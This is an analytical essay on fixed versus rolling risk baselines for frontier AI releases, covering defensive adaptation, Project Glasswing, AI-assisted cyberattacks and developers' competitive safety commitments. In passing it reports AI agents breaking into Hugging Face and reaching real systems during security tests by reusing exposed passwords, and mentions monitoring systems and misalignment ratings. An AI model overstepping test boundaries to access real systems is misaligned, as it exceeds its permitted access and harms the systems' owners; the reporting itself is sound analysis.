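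Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the wide release of new capabilities. Better forecasts also lengthen it by letting defenders start earlier. Toner includes uplift trials among the useful sources of warning.

Although Toner's article is about adaptation, it gives a reason to keep fixed thresholds. Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the most advanced models at any given time from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox in a garage. Preventing misuse concerns fixed capabilities, and with a fixed threshold defenders know when to start preparing. With a rolling baseline, they could miss that moment because each step is small.

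The buffer may also be too short. Toner is pessimistic about a world in which several new threats arrive within a few years alongside economic and political upheaval. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, expects something similar, predicting that within two to ten years AI will begin improving itself and exceed any present estimate of its limits. If so, the first step of the argument could fail for the most dangerous capabilities, because defences would not have caught up.

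### The ten releases with better defences

The earlier example of ten releases, which together raised a yearly risk from 1% to 4%, left out defences. Suppose that better defences now halve the risk, whether or not anyone uses AI:

| | No AI | All ten releases |
|---|---|---|
| Old defences | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| Better defences | 0.5% | 2.0% |

The actual risk today is 2%. That is 1 percentage point higher than in the pre-AI world with its old defences, and 1.5 points higher than in a pre-AI world with today's defences. If the limit is a 1-point increase, only the second increase exceeds it.

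Both figures are correct. The old-world comparison shows how much less safe people are than they used to be, while the comparison with equal defences shows how much safer they would be now without AI. Better defences would have lowered the risk by half a point without AI, and the old-world comparison subtracts that gain from the harm AI adds.

The two tests agree when the defences are very weak or very strong. Rises above the 1-point limit are in bold:

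| Defences cut the risk by | Risk today | Rise since the old world | Rise over a pre-AI world with the same defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0% | **3.0** | **3.0** |
| 25% | 3.0% | **2.0** | **2.25** |
| 50% | 2.0% | 1.0 | **1.5** |
| 60% | 1.6% | 0.6 | **1.2** |
| 70% | 1.2% | 0.2 | 0.9 |

They disagree when the defences cut the risk by at least half but by less than two thirds.

The choice also affects how many models developers can release. With the old defences, only three releases fit within the limit. If the better defences had been in place from the start, each release would have added 0.15 points, and the old-world test would have passed all ten releases, while the test with equal defences would have passed six. Under the old-world test, developers can add enough risk to cancel the whole safety gain from other people's defences.

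It also matters whether the defences depend on AI. A new vaccine developed without AI belongs on both sides of the comparison, because it could have existed in a world without AI, but a security patch for a flaw that only an AI model could find belongs only on the side with AI. Suppose that defences without AI cut the risk by a quarter, and AI-based defences cut the remaining risk by a third. Today's risk is still 2%, but the risk in a pre-AI world with the non-AI defences would be 0.75%. The rise is 1.25 points, which is still over the limit. It is fair to credit AI with the defences it makes possible, but evaluators would have to decide which those are, and a developer has an interest in claiming as many as it can.

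A rolling test detects almost none of this. Release 10 raises the risk from 1.85% to 2%, an increase of 0.15 percentage points, which is even further below the limit than the original 0.3.

### Project Glasswing: finding flaws faster than people can fix them

In April 2026 Anthropic deliberately created something like an adaptation buffer with a programme called Project Glasswing. The company's model Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Instead of releasing it to the public, Anthropic gave it to a group of large companies and more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair important software before others had similar models.

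According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws in a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Software like this has changed since 2021, and an estimate that ignored the changes would exaggerate how easily an attacker could break into it.

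Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, improved much more slowly. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and estimated that they contained 6,202 serious flaws. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,094 were real and serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75, or 14%. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

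Anthropic gave two reasons to expect more fixes than had been counted. Its 90-day period for private fixes had not yet run out, and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. It also admitted that it was adding to an overloaded system. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the low number of fixes odd and criticized the company for withholding details.

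The backlog has since grown. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that tracks security flaws, counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger in November, with only 217 marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 more fixes.

The ledger probably misses many fixes. In September it listed 202, but Anthropic said maintainers had fixed 421, and VulnCheck could not reconcile the figures. If the ledger still misses about half, the true share fixed is a little over 1%. Many findings may also be minor, duplicated or wrong, and maintainers of the widely used program curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports. So 1% is a poor measure of how much danger remains, but it shows that fixing flaws takes far longer than finding them.

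Companies that own their code adapt faster. In three weeks, business customers used a publicly available Claude model to fix more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in software they controlled. The same AI capability can therefore make the pre-AI baseline out of date for one program and leave it nearly accurate for another.

### Attackers adapted too

For several months defenders seemed to be ahead. In September the NCSC's Dave Chismon warned that AI would help attackers more than defenders, but software makers were issuing record numbers of patches and nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). On November 3 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said the Linux kernel alone had received more than a thousand security fixes in a month. Officials still saw no matching rise in the exploitation of flaws (Martin, 2026,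 *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers combining security-testing software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The tools work faster than people, search more thoroughly and learn immediately from their failures. They are also noisy, so defenders can easily detect them for now.

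The two November statements don't necessarily conflict, because attacks can rise while officials see no general surge in the exploitation of newly discovered flaws. The NCSC said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. An attacker can now take minutes to find a forgotten password key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

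This counts against the first step of the argument, which assumes that defenders have changed. Many victims of these attacks still had weaknesses that they could have had before AI, so a pre-AI baseline describes their defences fairly well, though it no longer describes the attackers.

AI also helps attackers more than defenders, for a reason that may last. An attack either works or fails, which gives an automated tool a clear signal to learn from. Defenders often have no clear sign of success, and they work on systems that people are using. An automated fix could take down a company's network, causing the disruption it was supposed to prevent, so a person has to check each risky action. Toner thinks defenders can benefit somewhat from using the newest models against attackers who have older ones, but Chismon's argument suggests this benefit will arrive slowly.

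Meanwhile, AI capabilities keep advancing. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that on December 1 the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. The NCSC advised them to expose less to the internet and to install patches within hours.

### Biology changes more slowly

Serious software flaws that Mythos Preview found took two weeks on average to fix. Biological defences rarely change that quickly. Regulators first authorised a Covid-19 vaccine about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. That was exceptionally fast, and health services then had to vaccinate billions of people one at a time.

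Toner, who is not a biosecurity expert, sketches ways to use the buffer in biology, including screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, watching for outbreaks, and developing vaccines and drugs that work against whole families of viruses. In their later essay, Kapoor and Narayanan also call for better screening of synthetic biology orders, along with tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. Both lists are mainly recommendations for governments and companies, so they are weak evidence that these steps have already been taken.

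The pre-AI world is therefore a more useful baseline in biology than in computer security. A biological attacker still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical laboratory skill, and the defences at each of these steps have probably changed less since 2021 than software has. Evaluators can measure how much a new model helps a novice without correcting much for new defences.

Adaptation in biology could still be rapid where it involves few organisations. If every major supplier of synthetic DNA began screening its orders properly, attackers would face a new obstacle within months. Evaluators would then have to include the screening on both sides of the comparison, as in the example with better defences.

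Slower adaptation also makes a rolling baseline more dangerous. In computer security, some of the risk each release adds may disappear as companies fix flaws, but in biology most of it will probably remain when the next release arrives.

### What adaptation costs, and whom it leaves out

Adapting takes money and work that a risk estimate doesn't include. Suppose the ten releases raise the yearly chance of harm from 1% to 4%, and governments spend billions on defences that bring it back to 1%. A comparison with the old world would show no added risk and leave out the billions spent. RAND, an American research organisation, makes a similar point about whole economies, arguing that the value of AI depends on how much of its benefit remains after the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption.

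Some of these costs come from security work that was already overdue. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. The Record reports that the agency's chief technology officer warned of a "patch wave", a rush of updates that companies and governments will have to install as AI uncovers old flaws. The government announced a £90 million package for the country's digital defences at the agency's 2026 conference. AI didn't create all of the flaws, but it has made putting off the fixes more expensive.

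Kapoor and Narayanan favour resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, but admit that it is hard to organise because legislators have to provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and warnings have to reach the organisations that need them. They don't think the American government is good at this. They describe Project Glasswing and a similar OpenAI grant programme as "important but insufficient on their own", because schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices remain poorly defended. In an assessment reported by DCNN Magazine, the NCSC expected AI to widen the gap between organisations that can afford to protect themselves and those that can't.

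An average can hide that gap. Suppose the figures in the ten-release example describe an organisation's yearly chance of suffering a serious attack. Well-funded organisations cut their risk from 4% to 1%, and an equal number of poorer ones cut theirs only to 3%. The average is 2%, one point above the old level, so it stays within the limit. The well-funded organisations are as safe as they were before AI, but the risk to the poorer ones has tripled. That risk could be even higher if attackers who fail against a bank move on to a school.

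Depending on AI can also create new weaknesses. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) warns that AI systems are still unreliable, and that building them into critical infrastructure could cause serious mistakes and give adversaries new targets. On a smaller scale, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model would need extensive access to personal data to judge whether a user's request was innocent, and that this access would give attackers a new way to steal the data. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, usually by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

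The calculation should include these weaknesses as well as the defences. If the better defences halve the risk to 2% but reliance on AI adds another 0.4 points, today's risk is 2.4%. That is 1.4 points above the risk in the old world and 1.9 points above the risk in a pre-AI world with the same defences. Both differences now exceed the limit. A rolling baseline would include the new weaknesses at each release, because people would already be relying on the earlier models.

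### Prediction, experiments and the acceptable level of risk

Adaptation makes a pre-AI baseline obsolete for predicting the effects of a release. A company deciding whether to release a model next month needs to know what would happen with today's attackers, defences and rival models. In the example with better defences, withholding release 10 would lower the risk from 2% to 1.85%. The company could not work this out from the 1% risk in the old world or the 0.5% risk in a better-defended one. In computer security, a forecast based on 2021 alone could be far too high or far too low.

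Experiments have become harder, largely because control groups without AI are hard to find. But researchers can still recreate some pre-AI conditions. They can use a new model to attack a 2021 browser on a test machine, and then an up-to-date browser. Repeating both attacks with only the tools of 2021 would cover all four combinations of old and new browsers and attack tools. The researchers could then estimate separately how much AI has helped attackers and how much patching has helped defenders. They can't recreate the habits of 2021, such as how carefully staff read their email, so the method works better for software than for institutions.

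A pre-AI baseline can still set the acceptable level of risk. Nobody can restore the climate of the nineteenth century, but governments agreed in Paris in 2015 to limit warming relative to pre-industrial temperatures, and building sea walls doesn't change that reference point. The analogy is imperfect because sea walls don't change the temperature, while better defences do lower the estimated risk from AI, so the standard should state exactly what it covers. The fourth step of the argument fails because a limit of "no more than 1 point above the level before AI" can rule out a release today, even though no one can return to that level.

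In ordinary risk management, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, an organisation decides during planning how much risk is acceptable, before it analyses the risk it faces. Society's adaptation to AI belongs in the analysis. If defences improve, the estimated risk falls and more models may pass the same standard.

Developers would still have to choose between the two comparisons in the example. The old world is the right baseline for asking whether people are less safe than before AI, as long as evaluators correct for threats that have grown for other reasons. A pre-AI world with today's defences is better for judging how much risk AI developers have added, because it doesn't let them count a hospital's new security system as a reason to take more risk. It is also the fairer baseline for setting a limit on developers, though evaluators would have to estimate the risk in a world that never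 existed.

Society may also decide to accept more risk in return for AI's benefits. The Frontier Model Forum says this decision needs public discussion and developers can't settle it alone. A baseline that moves forward with each release changes the accepted level of risk without that discussion.

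## Who pays when the baseline moves with competitors' releases?

A baseline also determines which companies pay for safeguards. If it moves forward with every release, the first developer to reach a dangerous capability adds the most risk and has to pay for strong protection, while developers that get there later can say they add little. If it stays fixed, every developer that accepts it pays, and those that don't gain an advantage.

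### What it costs to be first

In August 2026 OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time the company had paused any of its development over safety concerns. OpenAI acted because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test, and because early results suggested that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity.

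Stronger safeguards also take computing power and staff time to run. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. If the system flags a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to stop the work.

Much of the cost is staff time. Karnofsky describes Anthropic's 2025 effort to stop people from getting Claude's help with biological weapons. Engineers had to build filters into the company's products and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked, decided who should be exempt, and worked with outside platforms that sell access to Claude so that they ran the same filters.

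### A two-developer example

Suppose two developers are about to finish equally capable models. In this invented example, releasing a model is worth 10 to either of them, and being first adds a bonus, F, because early customers tend to stay. Safeguards cost S, set here at 3. Under a rolling baseline, only the first developer has to pay for them, because the second can say that its model adds nothing new.

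The first developer ends up with 10 + F − S and the second with 10, so waiting is better whenever S is greater than F. If S is 3, the first developer gets 11 when F is 4, which is better than waiting, but only 9 when F is 2, which is worse.

| Who pays for safeguards | First developer (F = 4) | Second developer (F = 4) | First developer (F = 2) | Second developer (F = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling baseline: only the first | 11 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
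| Fixed baseline: both | 11 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Fixed baseline, but the second has no policy | 11 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Fixed baseline, but the first has no policy | 14 | 7 | 12 | 7 |

When both developers pay for safeguards, going first is better by F, whatever the safeguards cost. A fixed baseline therefore doesn't make either developer wait for the other, but it doesn't discourage a race either. A rolling baseline discourages a race when F is small, which could benefit the public by giving defenders more time.

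The delay probably wouldn't last. If a developer loses 0.25 for each month it waits, the advantage of going second disappears after four months. The developer most likely to go first is the one that spends least on safeguards. Suppose one developer's safeguards are weaker and cost only 1. With F at 2, it gets 11 by going first and 10 by waiting, so it goes first, and its poorly protected model becomes the baseline for everyone else.

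Safeguards can also benefit the developers that adopt them. Williams and colleagues point out that a reputation for safety can attract customers, business partners and talented staff, and can put a company ahead of future regulation. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that OpenAI would have lost more researchers had it not paused. If such benefits were worth 2 to the first developer in the example, it would get 11 even with the smaller bonus, and would no longer gain by waiting.

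The example also assumes that the second developer can claim to add nothing, which isn't true if the first model is well protected and the second isn't. A rolling baseline that accounted for the first model's safeguards would put some of the burden on the second developer too. The burden on the first developer is therefore heaviest under policies that count the capabilities of a rival's model but ignore its safeguards.

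### When one developer skips its safeguards

A policy that does take rivals' safeguards into account has a different weakness. Suppose five developers have equally capable models and each spends 3 units on safeguards. If one developer removes its safeguards, the other four can argue that theirs no longer reduce the total risk much. If all four then remove theirs, the five developers save 15 units between them, and the public faces five unprotected models.

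Williams and colleagues describe a "race to the bottom", in which companies measure risk relative to competitors and the least responsible one sets the standard for the whole industry. The decline could be sudden, because a single release gives every other company an excuse to relax its safeguards at once. They also describe a slower version, in which each company relaxes its safeguards a little and nobody notices the total decline.

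Koessler and colleagues worry that when companies expect their rivals to be reckless, that expectation can be self-fulfilling, even if nobody has yet released a dangerous model. If two developers would each use safeguards as long as the other did, but each expects the other to skip them, both will skip them.

An open-weight release makes the decline permanent because nobody can recall downloaded weights. A company that has removed the safeguards from a closed model can restore them or withdraw the model, and its rivals then lose their excuse for weakening their own safeguards.

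An open-weight release also limits how long the first developer has to pay for safeguards. If they cost 0.5 a month, the developer spends 3 if an open-weight rival catches up after six months and 5 if the rival takes ten. The developer therefore saves money when someone else releases a dangerous model to everyone, but hospitals, software maintainers and governments then pay more to defend themselves.

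### Developers that never promised anything

Under a fixed baseline, a developer can't escape its obligations by pointing to a rival, but it can decline to adopt the baseline. In the table, the second developer gets 10 whether a rolling baseline excuses it or it has no policy, and the first developer's results are also the same in both cases. A fixed baseline binds followers only if they have accepted it or a law imposes it on them.

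The gap could be wider than the table shows, because customers might prefer the product that is released sooner and refuses less. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, said after OpenAI's pause that voluntarily slowing down "worsens your positioning in the race", as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*.

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", urging the American government to back an international system for slowing AI development. The signatories wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, although all would be better off if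 nobody defected.

The example can show when this description fits. Leave out the bonus for being first, and suppose that each unprotected model costs both developers 2.5, because accidents damage the whole industry's reputation:

- If both use safeguards, each gets 7.
- If only one does, it gets 4.5 and the other gets 7.5.
- If neither does, each gets 5.

A developer always gains 0.5 by skipping safeguards, but each developer gets 7 if both keep them and 5 if both skip them. Both would gain from an agreement they could enforce.

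Karnofsky doubts that the real race works like this, because he thinks some companies slightly behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. Perhaps they have less to lose from accidents. If each unprotected model reduced such a company's payoff by only 1, its payoff would be 8 when nobody used safeguards and 7 when everybody did. It would then refuse the agreement, and only a law could make it take part.

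Since Karnofsky wrote that in February 2026, some industry leaders have become more open to slowing down. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the need for a slowdown with White House officials. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. But both men work for a company at the front of the race, and Karnofsky's doubt was about the companies behind it. Staff at Google and Meta also signed the petition, but their signatures don't commit their employers to anything.

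### Anthropic's change of default

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 because of a collective-action problem. If one developer paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic adds that "this situation has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. The argument is therefore a prediction, and Anthropic still described it as one in July.

Anthropic's old policy already had an exception for reckless rivals. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor moving so fast that it was about to cause a global catastrophe, and the company promised to consult governments before using it. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cover any rival with poor safeguards that was near one of Anthropic's thresholds.

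According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't match them. Since the rewrite, it has started from a lower level for its more demanding safeguards, and it promises to go higher only if its competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

The starting point matters most when a company can't tell what its rivals are doing. Suppose Anthropic has clear evidence in two of ten situations that a rival is careless, has clear evidence in another two that all its rivals are careful, and can't tell in the other six. If it acts only on clear evidence, the old policy would require strong safeguards in eight situations. The new one would require them in two, unless Anthropic had a clear lead.

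One affected safeguard is protection against governments that try to steal model weights. Anthropic now recommends it for the whole industry but does not promise to provide it alone. Karnofsky argues that the company could not have built this protection in time. It expected to reach the relevant thresholds within about two years, and he saw no way to meet that deadline without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting its products so severely that the effect would be much the same.

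He argues more broadly that a safety policy should reduce risk as much as it can for a given amount of commercial harm. He thinks targets work when they are ambitious but achievable, and cites the filters against biological weapons, which he believes Anthropic would not have made as strong without the policy. He thinks an unachievable target distorts a company's priorities and eventually discredits the policy. He also thinks a company leading a race is better placed to propose a draw than one that has dropped out.

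Karnofsky works for the company he describes, and his account of the filters is the best available evidence that such a policy can change what a company does. He is only forecasting what a lone pause would achieve, since no leading company had tried one.

### The critics and a mixed verdict

Critics replied that Anthropic employees had repeatedly told them the old policy was binding, and that a promise means little if the company can rewrite it when it becomes burdensome. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave this impression and failed to correct it, although a footnote had always included the exception for rivals.

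Another objection is that a company is careful only if it acts carefully. If it speeds up to keep pace with careless rivals, it becomes one of them, and the world gains little from having it in the lead. Anthropic can answer that it has kept its existing protections and weakened only its promises about future ones. That answer will be harder to defend if a model arrives that needs the protections Anthropic no longer promises.

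Some critics also thought that one company obliged to prove its models safe was much better than none, because with none the whole industry could treat the absence of proof as normal. Others questioned Karnofsky's claim that regulation requiring ambitious safeguards is far off. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already asks companies to proceed only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. However, the code leaves room for comparisons with rivals. Williams and colleagues think it appears to allow them for security measures when the rival is an open-weight model, but find it unclear about other safeguards.

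Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), were at first rather negative about the rewrite but became more positive. They had thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, so they saw less to lose than other critics did. They accept that the collective-action problem is real, and they think Anthropic's new public reports and published safety goals partly make up for the lost promise to pause.

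But they think that if only strong regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should be campaigning for it harder than it is. They also think it could have promised more things that don't depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. Their largest worry about the rest of the industry, also a prediction, is that other companies, many of which modelled their policies on Anthropic's, will copy the weaker promises and leave out the reports.

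### Thresholds too expensive to cross

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous. Williams and Freund explain that declaring a high threshold crossed would have meant very costly safeguards or a pause, and that this incentive could have misled the public about the risk. Karnofsky, writing from inside the company, makes the same argument. He says that under the old policy Anthropic would constantly have needed to argue that its models were below the thresholds or that its protections were good enough.

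In the example, a developer that keeps quiet saves the 3 that safeguards cost. Suppose outsiders have a one in four chance of finding out, and discovery would cost the developer 8 in lost trust and fines. The expected loss is 2, which is less than the 3 saved, so the developer gains by keeping quiet. Outside reviewers could change this by raising the chance of discovery to one in two, which makes the expected loss 4. A company could also reduce what it has to do after declaring a threshold crossed. If that cost only 1, the company would do better to declare the crossing even with a one in four chance of discovery, but the public would get less protection.

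Anthropic mostly chose to reduce the burden of being honest, and it later told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. This fits the argument that companies are more candid when candor is less burdensome. The evidence is weak because Anthropic's models had also become much more capable, and the company had made the threshold harder to meet in July.

OpenAI's experience suggests the opposite. Its policy calls for halting further development at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards, making this one of the most expensive thresholds in the industry. OpenAI still told the public in August that Astra might have crossed it, and confirmed this in its September announcement. The company had planned to update the policy before any model reached that level, but was still rewriting it when Astra did. The Hugging Face break-in had already drawn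 public attention to OpenAI's models, so keeping quiet would have been riskier than usual.

Legal liability could add to the temptation. Williams and colleagues suggest that a company that recognises a risk, installs safeguards and later weakens them because of a rival may be easier to sue, since it can't claim the harm was unforeseeable. A follower that never acknowledged the risk might have a better defence.

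### Why staying above the weakest rival isn't enough

OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to limit how much their rivals' behaviour can affect their own. OpenAI will lower its safeguards in response to a careless rival only if it has confirmed the rival's release, judges that overall risk won't meaningfully rise, announces the change and stays more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that this policy still drew criticism when OpenAI introduced it in April 2025.

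The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, and it does prevent one kind. Suppose four developers all follow OpenAI's rule, and their safeguards score 80, 80, 80 and 20 on some scale of strength. The three strong ones may drop to 21, losing nearly three quarters of their protection. The decline stops there, because the weakest developer has no weaker rival and so can't go lower. If the weakest follows no such rule and drops to 5, the others may drop to 6.

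Tying safeguards to the industry average, which is one reading of the Frontier Model Forum's suggestion, would slow this decline but not stop it. If each of the three strong developers moves to the average of its rivals, their safeguards fall from 80 to 60, then to about 47, and reach 28 after five rounds. They keep approaching 20 as long as one developer stays there.

OpenAI's condition about overall risk is therefore the more important safeguard. A drop from 80 to 21 would probably fail it, because some attackers would not have switched to the weaker rival. A series of small drops might pass. OpenAI doesn't specify whether it would measure the increase in risk from its previous adjustment or from the level before the first one. Only the second method would detect a gradual decline.

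Anthropic's promises about competitors are meant to strengthen its safeguards. If it has clear evidence that no rival will soon match its most capable models, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This resembles the example's case where F is 4 and the first developer can sustain the safeguards. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, which is when the safeguards become hardest to sustain.

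Anthropic's promise to match rivals that are close behind applies only if all of them can make convincing safety arguments, so one rival that can't is enough to cancel it. If there are five such rivals, each with an independent 80% chance of meeting the condition, the chance that all five do is about 33%. At 90% each, it is about 59%.

Anthropic thinks a close race with at least one careless rival is likely. Its promises to delay don't cover this case, although the company says it would strongly consider pausing anyway. If it goes ahead partly because other developers are as dangerous, it must publish what it knows about their models and safeguards, how that affected its decision, what good it expects to do by continuing, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. Karnofsky describes the promises about competitors as a signal of intentions and thinks both their benefits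 and their drawbacks are "pretty low".

### What companies have done so far

Anthropic acted first on biology, applying stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In April, OpenAI had written that even its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in that area. In July, it treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry and added its own safeguards.

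OpenAI could not easily have used Anthropic's release as an excuse. OpenAI's baseline was the tools of 2021, which excluded Opus 4, and its clause about rivals applies only to poorly protected models. Anthropic carried the burden for about two months before OpenAI did. This is consistent with fixed baselines preventing followers from avoiding the burden, but OpenAI may have had other reasons to accept it, including its reputation.

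OpenAI's pause in August 2026 is a second case. A few days before OpenAI announced it, Anthropic had said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Axios called this a reversal of the companies' usual roles. OpenAI didn't cite Anthropic's position as a reason to carry on at full speed. Anthropic didn't follow OpenAI in pausing, and neither company stopped developing new models.

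No developer is publicly known to have lowered its safeguards under a clause about rivals. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI hasn't done so, because it would have to announce the change, but poor evidence for Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Those companies can take a rival's model into account when deciding whether their own has crossed a threshold, so they would have nothing to announce.

The clauses spread quickly. OpenAI and Google had none in their first policies. Anthropic broadened its exception in October 2024. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published policies that refer to other available models or tools in February 2025, and OpenAI added its clause in April. Williams and colleagues counted such clauses in at least six of thirteen policies by October 2025. By then Google had removed a statement that its adoption of safety measures might depend on others, but it still argued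 that some measures are worth much less if only one company adopts them. These clauses let companies follow a careless rival, and the predicted race to the bottom would begin when one of them used its clause.

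## Can fixed and rolling baselines be combined?

OpenAI's policy already combines the two baselines. It uses a fixed one to decide whether a model is dangerous and considers rivals only later, when it chooses safeguards. Companies, regulators and researchers have tried or suggested other combinations, and the series of ten releases shows when each would trip. The yearly chance of harm in that series starts at 1% and rises by 0.3 percentage points with every release, and the limit is a rise of 1 point. A fixed test trips at release 4, but a rolling test never does.

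A developer could run both tests and act if either result exceeds its limit. If both limits were 1 percentage point, the rolling test would rarely add anything. A release that raises the risk by more than 1 point also leaves it more than 1 point above the fixed baseline, unless the risk had already fallen below that baseline. Suppose better defences cut the risk from 1% to 0.2%, and a single release then raises it to 1.4%. The rise is 1.2 points from the rolling baseline, which exceeds the limit, but only 0.4 points from the fixed one. In other cases, the rolling figure is mostly useful for showing how much each release contributed.

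### Publishing both figures

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen recommend that developers specify which kind of baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. The first recommendation takes almost no effort. A developer could go slightly further and report both comparisons, for example that release 7 adds 0.3 points to the chance of harm, which is now 2.1 points higher than at the fixed date.

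The total would fall only if developers prepared to reduce it, and they have to start early. If releases come out monthly and a safeguard takes three months to build, developers have to start at release 1 to have it ready for release 4.

Of existing publications, Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest to giving results against both a fixed and a rolling baseline. Anthropic promises one every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports.

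Anthropic must publish extra analysis when it judges that AI systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its share of that risk is small. The analysis must cover its competitors, the benefits of continuing and its efforts to encourage regulation. If the argument about its share plays a major role, its board and an independent trust must also approve the report.

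In the ten-release series, these rules would produce an admission and a higher level of approval but wouldn't stop any release. The policy also gives no number for "high" risk. If Anthropic set the threshold at a 3% yearly chance, the extra duties would begin at release 7, when the chance reaches 3.1%.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) also uses "absolute" in an unusual sense, to mean the risk across the industry "if all AI developers had models and practices similar to ours". Its marginal figure is the risk that Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. Neither figure includes the risk from rivals' weaker practices, because the marginal one subtracts it and the absolute one assumes that all developers have practices similar to Anthropic's.

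Suppose AI has added 3 points of risk by release 10, but would have added only 0.9 if every developer had been as careful as Anthropic. The absolute figure would be a rise of 0.9 points, which is within the limit, while comparing the actual world with the fixed date would give a rise of 3. Anthropic's definition is still a good way to check whether its own conduct would be acceptable if everyone copied it.

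The marginal figure also leaves out a release's effect on other developers. Anthropic says these "acceleration dynamics" are hard to analyse and treats them as a caveat to its finding that its risks are low. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a review of the company's second report, rivals copy Anthropic's models by training on their outputs, its research spreads, and its success attracts investment to the field. If release 7 adds 0.3 points and brings release 8 forward by three months, it is also responsible for release 8's additional 0.3 points during those months.

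### How Anthropic rated the risks in 2026

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "very low", and the risks from AI sabotage and from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". Each of these three ratings covered both marginal and absolute risk. This is reasonable when the total risk is tiny, since a developer's share is usually no larger than the total. Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. None of these ratings was high, so the extra duties didn't apply.

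Ratings in words can hide a gradual rise. As Mowshowitz points out, nobody has strictly defined "very low", "low" or "medium". If "low" meant any yearly chance below 5%, all ten releases in the series would get the same rating.

In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour by the AI itself, to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as less confident than before because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Mowshowitz's review says Anthropic also rated the risks from automated research and biological weapons as low, so the extra duties would again not have applied.

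The August report also corrected an earlier rating. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that filters against biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations with Anthropic's models from May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 people took part. Anthropic gave its February rating of "very low but not negligible" about nine months into this period, and has since changed it to "low".

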